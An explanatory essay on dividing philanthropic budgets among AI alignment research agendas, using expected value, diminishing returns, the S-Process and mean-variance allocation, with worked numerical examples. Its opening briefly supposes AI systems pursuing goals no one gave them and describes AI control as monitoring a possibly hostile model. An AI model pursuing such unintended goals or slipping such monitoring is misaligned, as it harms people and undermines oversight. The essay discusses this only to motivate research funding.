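# How to divide resources among AI alignment research agendas under deep uncertainty

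## The problem of splitting a budget across alignment agendas

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The worry is that these systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process", as the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy put it in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Nobody knows how to rule this out for systems far more capable than today's, and researchers disagree about where to look for an answer. They pursue many separate lines of work, called alignment agendas, each with its own assumptions about what would make AI systems safe.

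Money, skilled people and computing power are scarce, so a foundation or laboratory that supports more than one agenda has to decide how much each gets. It has little idea which agendas will work, and some reason to suspect that several could fail for the same reason. Economists, engineers and gamblers have developed rules for choosing under uncertainty, but these rules conflict when applied to alignment. Under some, the funder puts the whole budget behind the most promising agenda, and under others it spreads the budget across several.

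### Agendas and who pays for them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace the internal computations that produce a model's answers, hoping to find a dangerous goal before it shows in the model's behaviour. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be hostile and design monitoring and restrictions that would keep it from doing much harm. In scalable oversight, people use AI systems to help them judge work they could not check alone, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question. Theorists, such as those at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, look for mathematical accounts of neural networks that would hold however capable the networks became.

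The usefulness of these agendas depends on different facts about the world. Control is most useful while people and weaker, trusted models can still catch a stronger one misbehaving. Theory might remain useful after that stage, but it might also arrive too late to matter. There are also far more than four agendas to choose from. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, through 323 documented events, and reports that money and research attention rarely coincide, and that one often trails the other by years.

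Private philanthropy pays for much of this work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who co-founded it, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder has recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and that its grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control.

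Laboratories are the other main source of support, mostly for their own staff. Anthropic, for example, has an interpretability group under Chris Olah, one of its co-founders. Some laboratories also support outside researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Trainees are also a resource to divide among agendas. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the projects offered at four training programmes by theme, treating each project as a bet on where the next researchers should go.

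### The scale of funding in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing new people and organisations into the work) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In 2017, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that gets most of its money from Coefficient, guesses that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on the field in total by mid-2026.

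Several other funders now give enough that they would have been dominant a few years ago. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 and appears to be directing several times that in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give about $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, plans to give $20–40 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists "AI resilience" as one of its three initial programmes, and a rough outside estimate puts its AI safety giving for 2026 at $250 million.

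Published totals usually differ, even for one funder in one year. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with the $351 million above. This is probably because Coefficient also funds AI policy work, which the smaller figure seems to leave out. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, gives a third figure for 2025, over $1 billion, which covers every cause Coefficient supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. That figure is easy to confuse with the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

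Multi-year grants also make annual spending hard to estimate. Coefficient's recent renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, commits $68 million over three years, so a billion dollars committed in one year may not all fund research that year. Outsiders who add up public grants miss the private ones, and they can count the same money twice when one funder gives it to another to distribute. These totals also cover only philanthropy. Laboratories seldom publish what they spend on their own safety teams and computing power, and that spending could be large.

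More money may follow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That sum covers all causes, and AI safety would get an unknown share. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

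Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where this money goes, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling up its impact. Grantmakers usually judge proposals one by one rather than dividing a budget all at once, and at Coefficient a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The share of money that goes to interpretability, control or theory therefore results from many separate decisions and may not follow any rule, though some funders and laboratories do fix percentages in advance. A rule for dividing the budget can be used to plan the split beforehand or to check the resulting split afterwards.

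### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty. Under risk, one knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, as with a bent coin whose chance of heads could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Deep uncertainty is the broadest term and covers any case in which one cannot settle on a single probability for the outcomes, or even on the list of outcomes. The bent coin is a mild case of it, because the possible outcomes are known to be heads and tails.

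Grantmakers regularly face questions with very different degrees of uncertainty. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grantmaking as less quantitative than some other philanthropy that aims at measurable impact. Grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. They save explicit calculation for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will get through Congress. Attendance is close to plain risk, since the odds can be estimated from earlier conferences. The bill is more ambiguous, because informed people could defend quite different odds. There is no past record for judging whether interpretability will still work on a system that can outthink its examiners, and even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. An agenda can succeed or fail, but it can also draw talented people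 away from something better, or help developers build more capable systems sooner.

Hindsight does not settle such questions quickly either. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Braun (2026) praised researchers who had pursued ambitious safety directions that did not succeed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability "was probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because of what the same people could have worked on instead. He was glad about ARC's theoretical work, judging it by what one could have known at the start. Redwood works on a competing agenda, so Shlegeris is not a neutral judge, and many researchers would reject his view. Still, if specialists cannot agree after years of published results whether an agenda did more good than harm, a funder who assigns an exact probability to its success is probably claiming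 to know more than they do.

### Expected value, variance, correlation and diminishing returns

Suppose a grant removes 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk if the research works and nothing if it fails, each with probability 0.5. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, or 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 points. Variance measures how far the outcomes spread around that average. It is the average of their squared distances from it, using the same weights. Both outcomes are 2 points from the average, so the variance is 4. A grant that is certain to remove 2 points has the same expected value and a variance of zero. A risk-neutral funder, who ranks options by expected value alone, would value the two grants equally.

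Now add a second risky grant just like the first, and let the funder put half the money into each. The expected value of the pair is still 2 points. Its variance depends on correlation, the degree to which the two tend to succeed or fail together:

- If they always succeed or fail together (a correlation of +1), the pair yields 4 points or nothing. The variance stays at 4, and splitting has achieved nothing.
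- If the success of one has no bearing on the other (a correlation of 0), the pair yields 4 points a quarter of the time, 2 points half the time and nothing the remaining quarter. The variance falls to 2.
- If one succeeds exactly when the other fails (a correlation of −1), the pair yields 2 points every time, and the variance is zero.

A funder who wants at least one agenda to succeed cannot judge agendas one at a time, because two that look different may share a failure mode, a condition under which both would fail.

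A donor choosing between agendas needs to estimate each one's marginal value, the good the next dollar would do given the funding the agenda already has. Suppose the first $10 million given to an agenda removes 3 points of risk, the second $10 million removes 2 and the third removes 1. The average is 2 points per $10 million, but if the pattern holds, another $10 million would remove less than 1. Returns tend to diminish because the best people and the most obvious projects absorb the first money. They can also rise for a while, since a team with too few researchers or too little computing power may produce nothing useful. Coefficient's decision to start Resolution off with $160 million is consistent with rising returns, though it could equally reflect confidence in the team.

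### Payoffs, beliefs, criterion and time horizon

A rule for splitting a budget depends on a payoff, a set of beliefs, a criterion and a time horizon. Keeping these separate is useful because two funders who disagree about one can easily think they disagree about another.

The payoff is whatever the funder wants more of, together with some account of how money produces it. A funder could choose percentage points of catastrophe risk removed or the number of researchers trained, and these two measures could rank the same agendas differently. The dollar totals above are an input, not a payoff, and Coefficient Giving calls them a proxy.

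A funder's beliefs are the probabilities they assign to different states of the world, with either a single number or a range for each state. Many apparent disagreements about strategy are disagreements about these probabilities. For example, *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* predicts that superintelligence built on anything like current alignment theory would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. It therefore seeks technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. A funder with the same aim but more confidence in current methods would fund different work.

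The criterion is the rule a funder uses to choose a split, given payoffs and beliefs. A funder might pick the split with the highest expected value, or the one that does best if the least favourable plausible belief is correct. Two people who agree on every probability and payoff can still divide the money differently if they use different criteria, and more facts about AI would not resolve their disagreement.

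The last consideration is the time horizon, which covers how many rounds of funding there will be, whether money can move between agendas from one round to the next, and how late a result can arrive and still be useful. One team at Coefficient Giving plans only for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the funder's other AI teams hedge across different dates. Coefficient also argues that a dollar today is worth more to an organisation than a dollar in two years, because hiring and planning take time. The size of later budgets is also uncertain. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading laboratories are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that major donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One commenter replied that this might matter less than it seems, because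 safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. Rules that assume a long series of similar bets are hard to apply to alignment because an existential catastrophe would happen only once, even though grant rounds recur every year.

### The two-agenda example

A small numerical problem allows a direct comparison of the rules. Its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real agenda.

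A funder can divide one budget between two agendas, A and B. The funder does not know whether it is in world G, where today's alignment methods carry over to much stronger AI systems, or world H, where they do not. An agenda's payoff is the number of percentage points of catastrophe risk it removes if it gets the whole budget. Payoffs are proportional to money, so half the budget buys half the payoff, and the payoffs of the two agendas add up.

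The example has two versions, which differ only in agenda B. In the hedging case, B does best in the world where A fails. B might be theoretical work aimed at systems that current methods cannot handle. In the correlated case, B does best in the same world as A. Here B might be a less fragile variant of A's approach.

| | Payoff in world G | Payoff in world H | Expected value at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
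| Agenda A (both cases) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Agenda B, hedging case | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Agenda B, correlated case | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The probability of world G is q. The funder's best guess is q = 0.5, but it considers any value from 0.3 to 0.8 plausible. This range is not centred on the best guess and does not have to be.

At the best guess of q = 0.5, the expected value of A is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. The expected value of B is 4 points in both the hedging case (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6) and the correlated case (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2). B's variance is also the same in both cases, since each outcome is 2 points from the average. The two cases therefore differ only in how B's outcomes relate to A's. At other values of q, B's expected value also differs between the cases. As world G becomes more probable, it falls in the hedging case and rises in the correlated case.

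The funder has to choose x, the share of the budget that goes to A, with the remaining 1 − x going to B. The number of points removed is then:

- in the hedging case, 10x + 2(1 − x) in world G and 6(1 − x) in world H;
- in the correlated case, 10x + 6(1 − x) in world G and 2(1 − x) in world H.

For example, when x = 0.5, the funder removes 6 points in G and 3 in H in the hedging case, and 8 points in G and 1 in H in the correlated case. Both cases average 4.5 points at the best guess.

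The example simplifies the real problem in ways that affect the answers. Payoffs are proportional to funding, so there are no diminishing returns, and no other donor funds either agenda. With only two possible worlds, the correlation between A and B must be −1, as in the hedging case, or +1, as in the correlated case, whereas real agendas presumably fall somewhere in between. The funder also has a complete list of possible worlds, so the example includes ambiguity about q but not the more severe kind of deep uncertainty, in which the true state of the world is one that nobody listed.

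## Funding the highest expected value at the margin

A risk-neutral funder gives each dollar to the agenda where they expect it to do the most good. The rule can look reckless when nobody knows which agendas work. Its defenders reply that a donor who spreads money to be safe mostly protects their own record and does little for the people the money is supposed to help.

### The case for a single recipient

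The best-known version of the argument is *Giving your all*, an article in the magazine Slate by the economist Landsburg (1997). A donor who gives $100 to CARE, which fights hunger, rather than to the American Cancer Society has judged that CARE is the better use of $100. World hunger is about as large after the gift as before it, so the same judgement should settle where the next $100 goes. Landsburg also imagines a donor who hears that a stranger has just given to CARE. Few people would respond by switching their own gift to the American Cancer Society. But the donor's own earlier gift had the same effect on CARE as a stranger's would have, so it gives no reason to switch either. Landsburg suspects that people who split their giving often do it to feel good about themselves.

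Let a and b be the marginal values of two charities. A small gift of D dollars hardly changes a or b, so giving a share x to the first charity and the rest to the second does about D × [ax + b(1 − x)] of good. This is linear in x, so unless a and b are equal, it is highest when the whole gift goes to the charity with the higher marginal value.

Investors diversify to protect their own wealth, but an impartial donor has no such stake in their own grants. *On not diversifying charity* gives an example. One charity has $10 million and saves a life for every $1,000, while another has $5 million and saves 0.9 lives for the same sum. Either might be a fraud. A donor with $100 to give could split it to make it less likely that all of it is wasted. But the two charities already have $15 million between them, so moving $50 from one to the other barely changes the risk to the people they serve. Splitting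 therefore makes much more sense for donors who care about how many lives they personally save than for donors who care about how many people die.

The same reasoning supports long shots. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended them in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving". He argued that a funder can accept that most of its grants will fail if a few large successes more than make up for them. A grant with a 5% chance of reducing catastrophe risk by 4 percentage points reduces it by 0.2 points in expectation, so a risk-neutral funder prefers it to a grant that is certain to reduce the risk by 0.1 points.

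In the two-agenda example, a funder who gives a share x to agenda A expects to remove 5x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + x points. This is largest when x = 1, so everything goes to A, and the funder achieves nothing if the world turns out to be H. The best allocation is the same in the hedging and correlated cases, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whatever the correlation.

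The answer also depends on q, the probability of world G. Agenda A is worth 10q points in expectation. In the hedging case, B is worth 6 − 4q, so A is better only when q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. In the correlated case, B is worth 2 + 4q, so A is better only when q is above 1/3. Both thresholds lie within the range of 0.3 to 0.8 that the funder finds plausible, so a modest change in the funder's estimate of q can move the whole budget from one agenda to the other.

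### How diminishing returns spread the money

Landsburg's argument assumes the gift is small. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes that a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can lower the value of further money enough that another charity becomes the better choice. Large alignment funders are normally in this situation. Coefficient Giving's budget, for example, is big enough to change what the next dollar achieves in almost any agenda.

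Suppose that an agenda's results grow with the square root of its funding. The whole budget still buys 5 expected points from A or 4 from B, but half the budget now buys about 71% of that, and not 50%. The funder wants the x that maximises

5√x + 4√(1 − x).

If A receives a share x of the budget and B receives the rest, the marginal value of funding is 5/(2√x) in A and 4/(2√(1 − x)) in B. The funder can gain by moving money to the agenda with the higher marginal value until the two are equal. This happens when (1 − x)/x = 16/25, so x = 25/41, which gives about 61% to A and 39% to B. A risk-neutral funder would choose this split in both the hedging case and the correlated case, because it follows from diminishing returns alone.

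Under the rule of equal marginal value, a funder divides money so that the next dollar would do the same good in every funded agenda, and gives nothing to an agenda whose first dollar would do less. In the example, another 1% of the budget would remove about 0.032 points in either agenda.

The best split removes 6.40 points in expectation, while giving everything to A removes 5. An equal split removes 6.36, less than 1% below the best, so the funder loses much more by funding only A than by getting the exact percentages wrong. The best percentages depend on how fast returns diminish, which nobody has measured for alignment research. If results grew with funding to the power 0.9, the best split would give A 90% of the money. If they grew with the logarithm of funding, it would give A 56%.

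Several practical factors can change the split even when A and B stay equally promising. The table keeps the square-root returns and changes one factor at a time.

| Situation | Share of the funder's budget that goes to A |
|---|---|
| No complications | 61% |
| Another donor has given A half as much as the funder's whole budget | 41% |
| Another donor has given A 1.6 times the funder's budget | 0% |
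| A can hire enough good people to use only 40% of the budget | 40% |
| B must spend 30% of the budget on set-up before it produces anything | 43% |
| B must spend 40% of the budget on set-up | 100% |

The rule applies to an agenda's total funding, so other donors matter. Once someone else has paid for most of A, the risk-neutral funder gives mostly or entirely to B, even though A is more productive. Landsburg can be right about small donors for the same reason. A donor whose gift is tiny compared with everyone else's money should give all of it to whichever agenda is furthest below its best total.

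A fixed cost can raise or lower B's share of the funding. With a 30% set-up cost, B gets more than it would without one, because the funder has to pay for the set-up as well as the research. At 40%, the funder does better to give B nothing. To see this, the funder has to compare the total value of funding both agendas with the value of funding only one. Comparing marginal values would not show it, because the first dollar to B achieves nothing at either set-up cost.

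If every funder fills the gaps that others leave, each has a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts this with business investment, where the earliest investors get the most equity per dollar. A philanthropist who gives last can let others pay for the popular projects and save money for causes that no other funder cares about.

### The S-Process

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure close to the rule of equal marginal value. It is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

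1. The fund recruits outside evaluators, called recommenders, who study the applications. Six took part in the second half of 2023.
2. For each applicant they want to fund, recommenders draw a curve of its marginal value at each level of funding. In an early round they did this by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend of the curve in between. They could also assign value to "hold", an imaginary applicant that stood for saving the money.
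3. An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn. On each turn it gives a small sum, $1,000 in that early round, to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves. It repeats this until the money runs out.
4. Recommenders look at the resulting grants, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and redraw their curves until the end of the last meeting.
5. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to set how much money each one directs. They can also adjust the final grants.

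With only one recommender, the algorithm would distribute money until the marginal value of funding each applicant was equal. With several, the result depends on how they disagree. Suppose two recommenders have $400,000 to distribute among three applicants, in steps of $100,000. The numbers are the values they place on each successive step.

| Applicant | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Average |
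|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Q | 7, 5, 3 | 7, 5, 3 | 7, 5, 3 |
| R | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 5, 4, 3 |

When they take turns, recommender 1 gives to P twice and recommender 2 gives to R twice. Q gets nothing, although it is the only applicant both of them like, because a second grant to their favourite is still worth 8 to each recommender and a first grant to Q is worth 7. If the algorithm instead allocated the money using the average of their curves, Q would get $200,000 and P and R would get $100,000 each. Both recommenders would prefer this, because by their own curves it is worth 22 to each of them (10 from their favourite and 12 from Q), compared with 18 (10 + 8) from taking turns.

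The fund says it designed its system to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund. That is a reasonable choice if the best research ideas tend to look bad to most people at first. Because the algorithm takes turns between recommenders, they also don't need a common unit of value. A recommender who doubles all their numbers gains no influence under this system, but would under a simple average.

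According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the 2025 round added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" to the algorithm. It used the average of everyone's curves, weighted so that each person had equal influence, and directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended. The human recommenders sat on three panels, called Main, Freedom and Fairness, each with a planned budget.

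Two grantees from that round resemble the applicants in the table. The Freedom panel recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the Main panel recommended $46,000 and the Fairness panel and the synthetic recommender recommended nothing. For FAR AI, a research nonprofit, the synthetic recommender recommended $676,000 of the $919,000 total, and all three panels recommended smaller sums. A recommendation of zero does not necessarily mean a low opinion of the applicant, because money from one panel can reduce the value that others see in giving more.

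The S-Process also accounts for other donors. In 2023 Tallinn was the largest funder of both the fund's round and a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed chose its grants first, and the fund included them in its calculation to avoid paying twice for the same work. In 2025 applicants could choose to receive part of their funding as a pledge to match outside donations. The algorithm raised the evaluations of those who did, to reflect the extra money they would attract.

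In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a successor platform that extends this to many independent funders, with about $20 million planned for its first round. Participants list the order in which they would fund projects, moving to the next one when more money for the current one would do no more good. If one funder would support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If their budgets are equal, the first pays $50,000 in total and the second pays $100,000. This reduces the advantage of giving last, though a funder can still gain by understating how much they value a popular project.

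The marginal value curves are guesses, and applicants can influence them. Suppose an applicant's marginal value falls linearly from v at the first dollar to zero at M dollars, and the money runs out when marginal value reaches some level c. The applicant then gets M(1 − c/v). An applicant who persuades a recommender that M is $400,000 rather than $200,000 doubles its grant, even if v stays the same.

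Each curve also describes one applicant alone. A recommender who thinks two agendas would fail for the same reason can record this only by lowering one of the curves by hand. This limitation matters little to a risk-neutral funder, because correlation does not affect expected value unless the agendas' payoffs interact, but it is serious for a risk-averse one.

### Risk to the world and risk to one's own gift

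Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that a rational donor need not be risk-neutral. Expected value weights each additional gain by the probability, p, of getting at least that much. Buchak lets donors use a different weight, r(p), which rises from 0 to 1 as p does. A risk-avoidant donor might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to gains that come only if things go well. Under that weighting, a 50% chance of removing 4 points of risk is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1 point, compared with an expected value of 2, so the donor would rather remove 1.5 points for certain.

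Such a donor often has reason to split. In Buchak's main example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 if it is not. If each charity has a 0.5 probability of being effective, giving all $200 to one is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 units under the squared weights. Splitting is also worth 2.5 if the charities are effective in the same circumstances, but it is worth 2.625 if their effectiveness is independent, and 3 if one is effective exactly when the other is not. A risk-neutral donor would value all of these options at 3.

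In the two-agenda example with proportional returns, applying the squared weights to the points removed leads to very different allocations from maximizing expected value. In the hedging case, the donor gives 2/7 of the budget, or 29%, to A, which removes about 4.3 points in either world. In the correlated case, they give everything to B, which they value at 3 points, compared with 2.5 for A. Splitting the budget cannot help there because both agendas do badly in world H.

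Buchak makes a parallel argument about ambiguity. A donor might know that one of two charities has a 0.25 chance of success and the other a 0.75 chance, but not which is which. Splitting the donation then protects the donor against being wrong about the probabilities.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that donors may have various reasons to split their giving in realistic cases, but rejects risk aversion as one of them. In Snowden's view, people may reasonably accept less on average for their own peace of mind when a choice affects themselves. A donor who does the same on behalf of strangers gives them less expected welfare, and Snowden thinks the donor should maximise it instead.

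Even if Snowden is wrong about this, Buchak's argument for splitting has limits. The $200 example assumes that the donor's gift is the only source of risk, and Buchak points out that the conclusion can change without this assumption. A risk-avoidant donor may give everything to a charity that insures against an existing danger. The same donor may also give everything to one charity if others have already given at least $200 more to the other, because this brings the combined donations closer to balance.

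Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) make this a general objection in *On the desire to make a difference*. They distinguish aversion to risk in how good the world is from aversion to risk in how much difference one makes oneself. They argue that people who split their giving often have the second attitude while believing that they are simply trying to do good. In one of their examples, Mustafa thinks that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no net good. Splitting his donation between them, rather than giving to one, cuts the chance that all his money is wasted from 50% to perhaps 25%, which comforts him but does not make the world any safer.

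The two attitudes can lead a donor to opposite grants. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of a disaster that would reduce its value from 100 to 0. A steady grant adds 2 whatever happens. An insurance grant adds 20 if there is a disaster and nothing otherwise. Both add 2 in expectation, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent. The last two columns apply the squared weights, first to the donor's own contribution and then to the state of the world.

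| | World if disaster strikes (10%) | World otherwise (90%) | Value if averse to wasting the gift | Value if averse to a bad world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady grant | 2 | 102 | 2 | 83 |
| Insurance grant | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | 84.8 |

A donor who fears wasting the gift strongly prefers the steady grant, because the insurance grant does nothing nine times out of ten. A donor who fears a bad world would choose the insurance grant even if it added only 15 in a disaster. Greaves similarly told 80,000 Hours that someone who mainly wants to be sure of making some difference should not work on extinction risk, because one person's effort is very unlikely to change the outcome.

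Greaves and colleagues also argue that aversion to making no difference can lead a donor to choose something plainly worse. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world, left alone, is worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). One grant would make it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Another would make it worth 10 on heads and 21 on tails. Both grants give a one-half chance of 10, but the other half is worth 20 under the first grant and 21 under the second, so anyone who cares only about the world should prefer the second. But the first grant adds 10 for certain, while the second adds 0 or 21. A donor who weights their own contribution by squaring the one-half chance of adding 21 values the grants at 10 and 5.25, and picks the first.

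The problem gets worse when many donors reason this way. In another of their cases, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but causes a small harm, and a risky one, which saves either none or four. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them succeeds. If each harm is equivalent to a tenth of a life, the two safe projects together do 3.8 lives' worth of good, while the two risky ones are certain to save four lives. Donors who dislike the thought of saving nobody may still both choose the safe projects. Alignment funders could make the same mistake if each insisted on a balanced set of grants, when the field would do better with each backing a different risky agenda.

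These arguments do not defeat every form of concern with one's own impact. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions that avoid the problems, for example by comparing the range of possible differences without matching them coin toss by coin toss, or by not treating inaction as the default baseline. Greaves and colleagues argue that in these cases the wish to make a difference oneself is not pure benevolence, though they do not call it immoral. Their claim is still awkward for a foundation that justifies a diversified portfolio by the good it does for others.

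Alignment funders have a further reason to be risk-neutral, at least when all that matters is whether a catastrophe happens. The payoffs in the two-agenda example are themselves changes in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that without the funder, the risk of catastrophe is 20% in world G and 40% in world H, or 30% overall at q = 0.5. With proportional returns in the hedging case, giving everything to A lowers the overall risk to 25%. The 29% split that guarantees 4.3 points lowers it to about 25.7%, and giving everything to B lowers it to 26%. However much someone dreads catastrophe, they have no reason to accept 25.7% when 25% is available. Buchak's weights give the same answer when applied to the catastrophe itself, because if r rises with p, a higher chance of survival always has a higher value.

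This reasoning fails if some catastrophes are much worse than others, because a risk-averse donor could give up some expected value to prevent the worst ones. It also depends on a single value of q. In the hedging case, if q is 0.3 instead of 0.5, giving everything to A removes 3 points in expectation, while giving everything to B removes 4.8.

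## Mean–variance allocation

Mean–variance allocation is an investment rule that, unlike expected value, takes correlation into account. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, proposed that an investor should want a high expected return and a low variance of return. He rejected maximising expected return alone because it never makes a diversified portfolio better than every undiversified one, and he thought diversification "both observed and sensible". Landsburg and Snowden would not accept that diversification is sensible for charity. For a funder who does accept it, the rule specifies precisely which agendas to combine and in what proportions.

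### Markowitz's rule

Markowitz calls a portfolio efficient when no other offers a higher expected return without more variance, or a lower variance without less expected return. There are usually many efficient portfolios, so the investor also has to decide how much expected return to give up for less variance. A common method is to maximise

expected payoff − (λ/2) × variance,

where λ (lambda) is the investor's aversion to variance. When λ is zero, this is the expected-value rule. At q = 0.5, agenda A in the two-agenda example has an expected value of 5 and a variance of 25. At λ = 0.1, a funder values it at 5 − 0.05 × 25 = 3.75 points, and would rather remove 4 points for certain.

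The variance of a portfolio depends on the covariances between its agendas. In each world, an agenda's value deviates from its expected value by some amount. The covariance of two agendas is the average, over all the worlds, of the product of their deviations. It is positive if the agendas tend to do well together and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. An agenda's covariance with itself is its variance. If agenda i gets a share wᵢ of the budget, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of agendas i and j, the portfolio's variance is the sum of wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ over all i and j.

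Now put the covariances in a square table, the covariance matrix Σ, and the expected payoffs in a list m. The best shares are

w = (1/λ) Σ⁻¹(m − c),

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix and c is a constant, subtracted from every expected payoff, that makes the shares add up to 1. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, give this solution in slightly different notation. It sometimes calls for negative shares, which a funder cannot give. Ruling them out leaves no simple formula, but a computer finds the answer easily.

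The formula is easier to understand through the condition behind it. In the best portfolio, every funded agenda has the same value of

expected payoff − λ × covariance with the whole portfolio.

This is the rule of equal marginal value, with each agenda's marginal value adjusted for risk. The adjustment lowers the value of an agenda that does well when the rest of the portfolio does well, and raises the value of one that does well when the rest fails. An agenda's own variance affects the adjustment only in proportion to its share of the budget, so that variance hardly matters for a small grant.

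An agenda's own variance also matters less as the number of agendas grows. If N agendas get equal shares, each with variance V and each pair with covariance C, the portfolio's variance is V/N + (1 − 1/N)C. With V = 4 and C = 2, the portfolio's variance is 2.2 for ten agendas and 2.02 for a hundred, and it never falls below 2. Markowitz's example was that sixty railway securities are less well diversified than the same number spread across railways, utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Similarly, an alignment funder would want to know which techniques share failure modes, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines for seven techniques.

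### The two-agenda example under the rule

At q = 0.5, a funder who gives a share x to A expects to remove 4 + x points in both cases. In the hedging case, each outcome is 7x − 2 away from that average (above it in one world and below it in the other). The variance is therefore (7x − 2)², and the funder maximises

4 + x − (λ/2)(7x − 2)².

Raising x increases expected value at a rate of 1 and the variance penalty at a rate of 7λ(7x − 2). The two rates are equal when x = 2/7 + 1/(49λ).

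In the correlated case, the variance is (2 + 3x)², and the same steps give x = 1/(9λ) − 2/3. In both cases, if the formula gives a value below 0% or above 100%, the funder uses 0% or 100%, respectively.

| λ | Share to A, hedging case | Share to A, correlated case |
|---|---|---|
| 1/35 (about 0.03) or less | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 0% |

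The shares at λ = 0.1 are similar in the two cases, but the funder gives money to B for different reasons. In the hedging case, B does well where A fails. The split that Buchak's risk-avoidant donor would choose, with 2/7 of the budget in A, has no variance, so even an extremely cautious funder keeps 29% in A. The remaining term, 1/(49λ), is the extra amount the funder bets on A for its higher expected value. In the correlated case, B is steadier than A but does not offset A's failures, and the funder moves money to B much as an investor moves money from stocks to cash. At λ = 0.1 the funder removes 5.9 points in G and 3.1 in H in the hedging case, and 7.8 and 1.1 in the correlated case.

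If B's expected value falls while its spread stays the same, a funder with λ = 0.1 still gives B some money as long as its expected value is above 1.5 points in the hedging case, compared with 3.5 in the correlated case. The funder would therefore put a little into a hedging agenda that removed 3.6 points of risk in world H and added 0.4 points in world G. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) makes the same point about investments, noting that even an asset with a negative expected return can command a high price if it does well when the market does badly.

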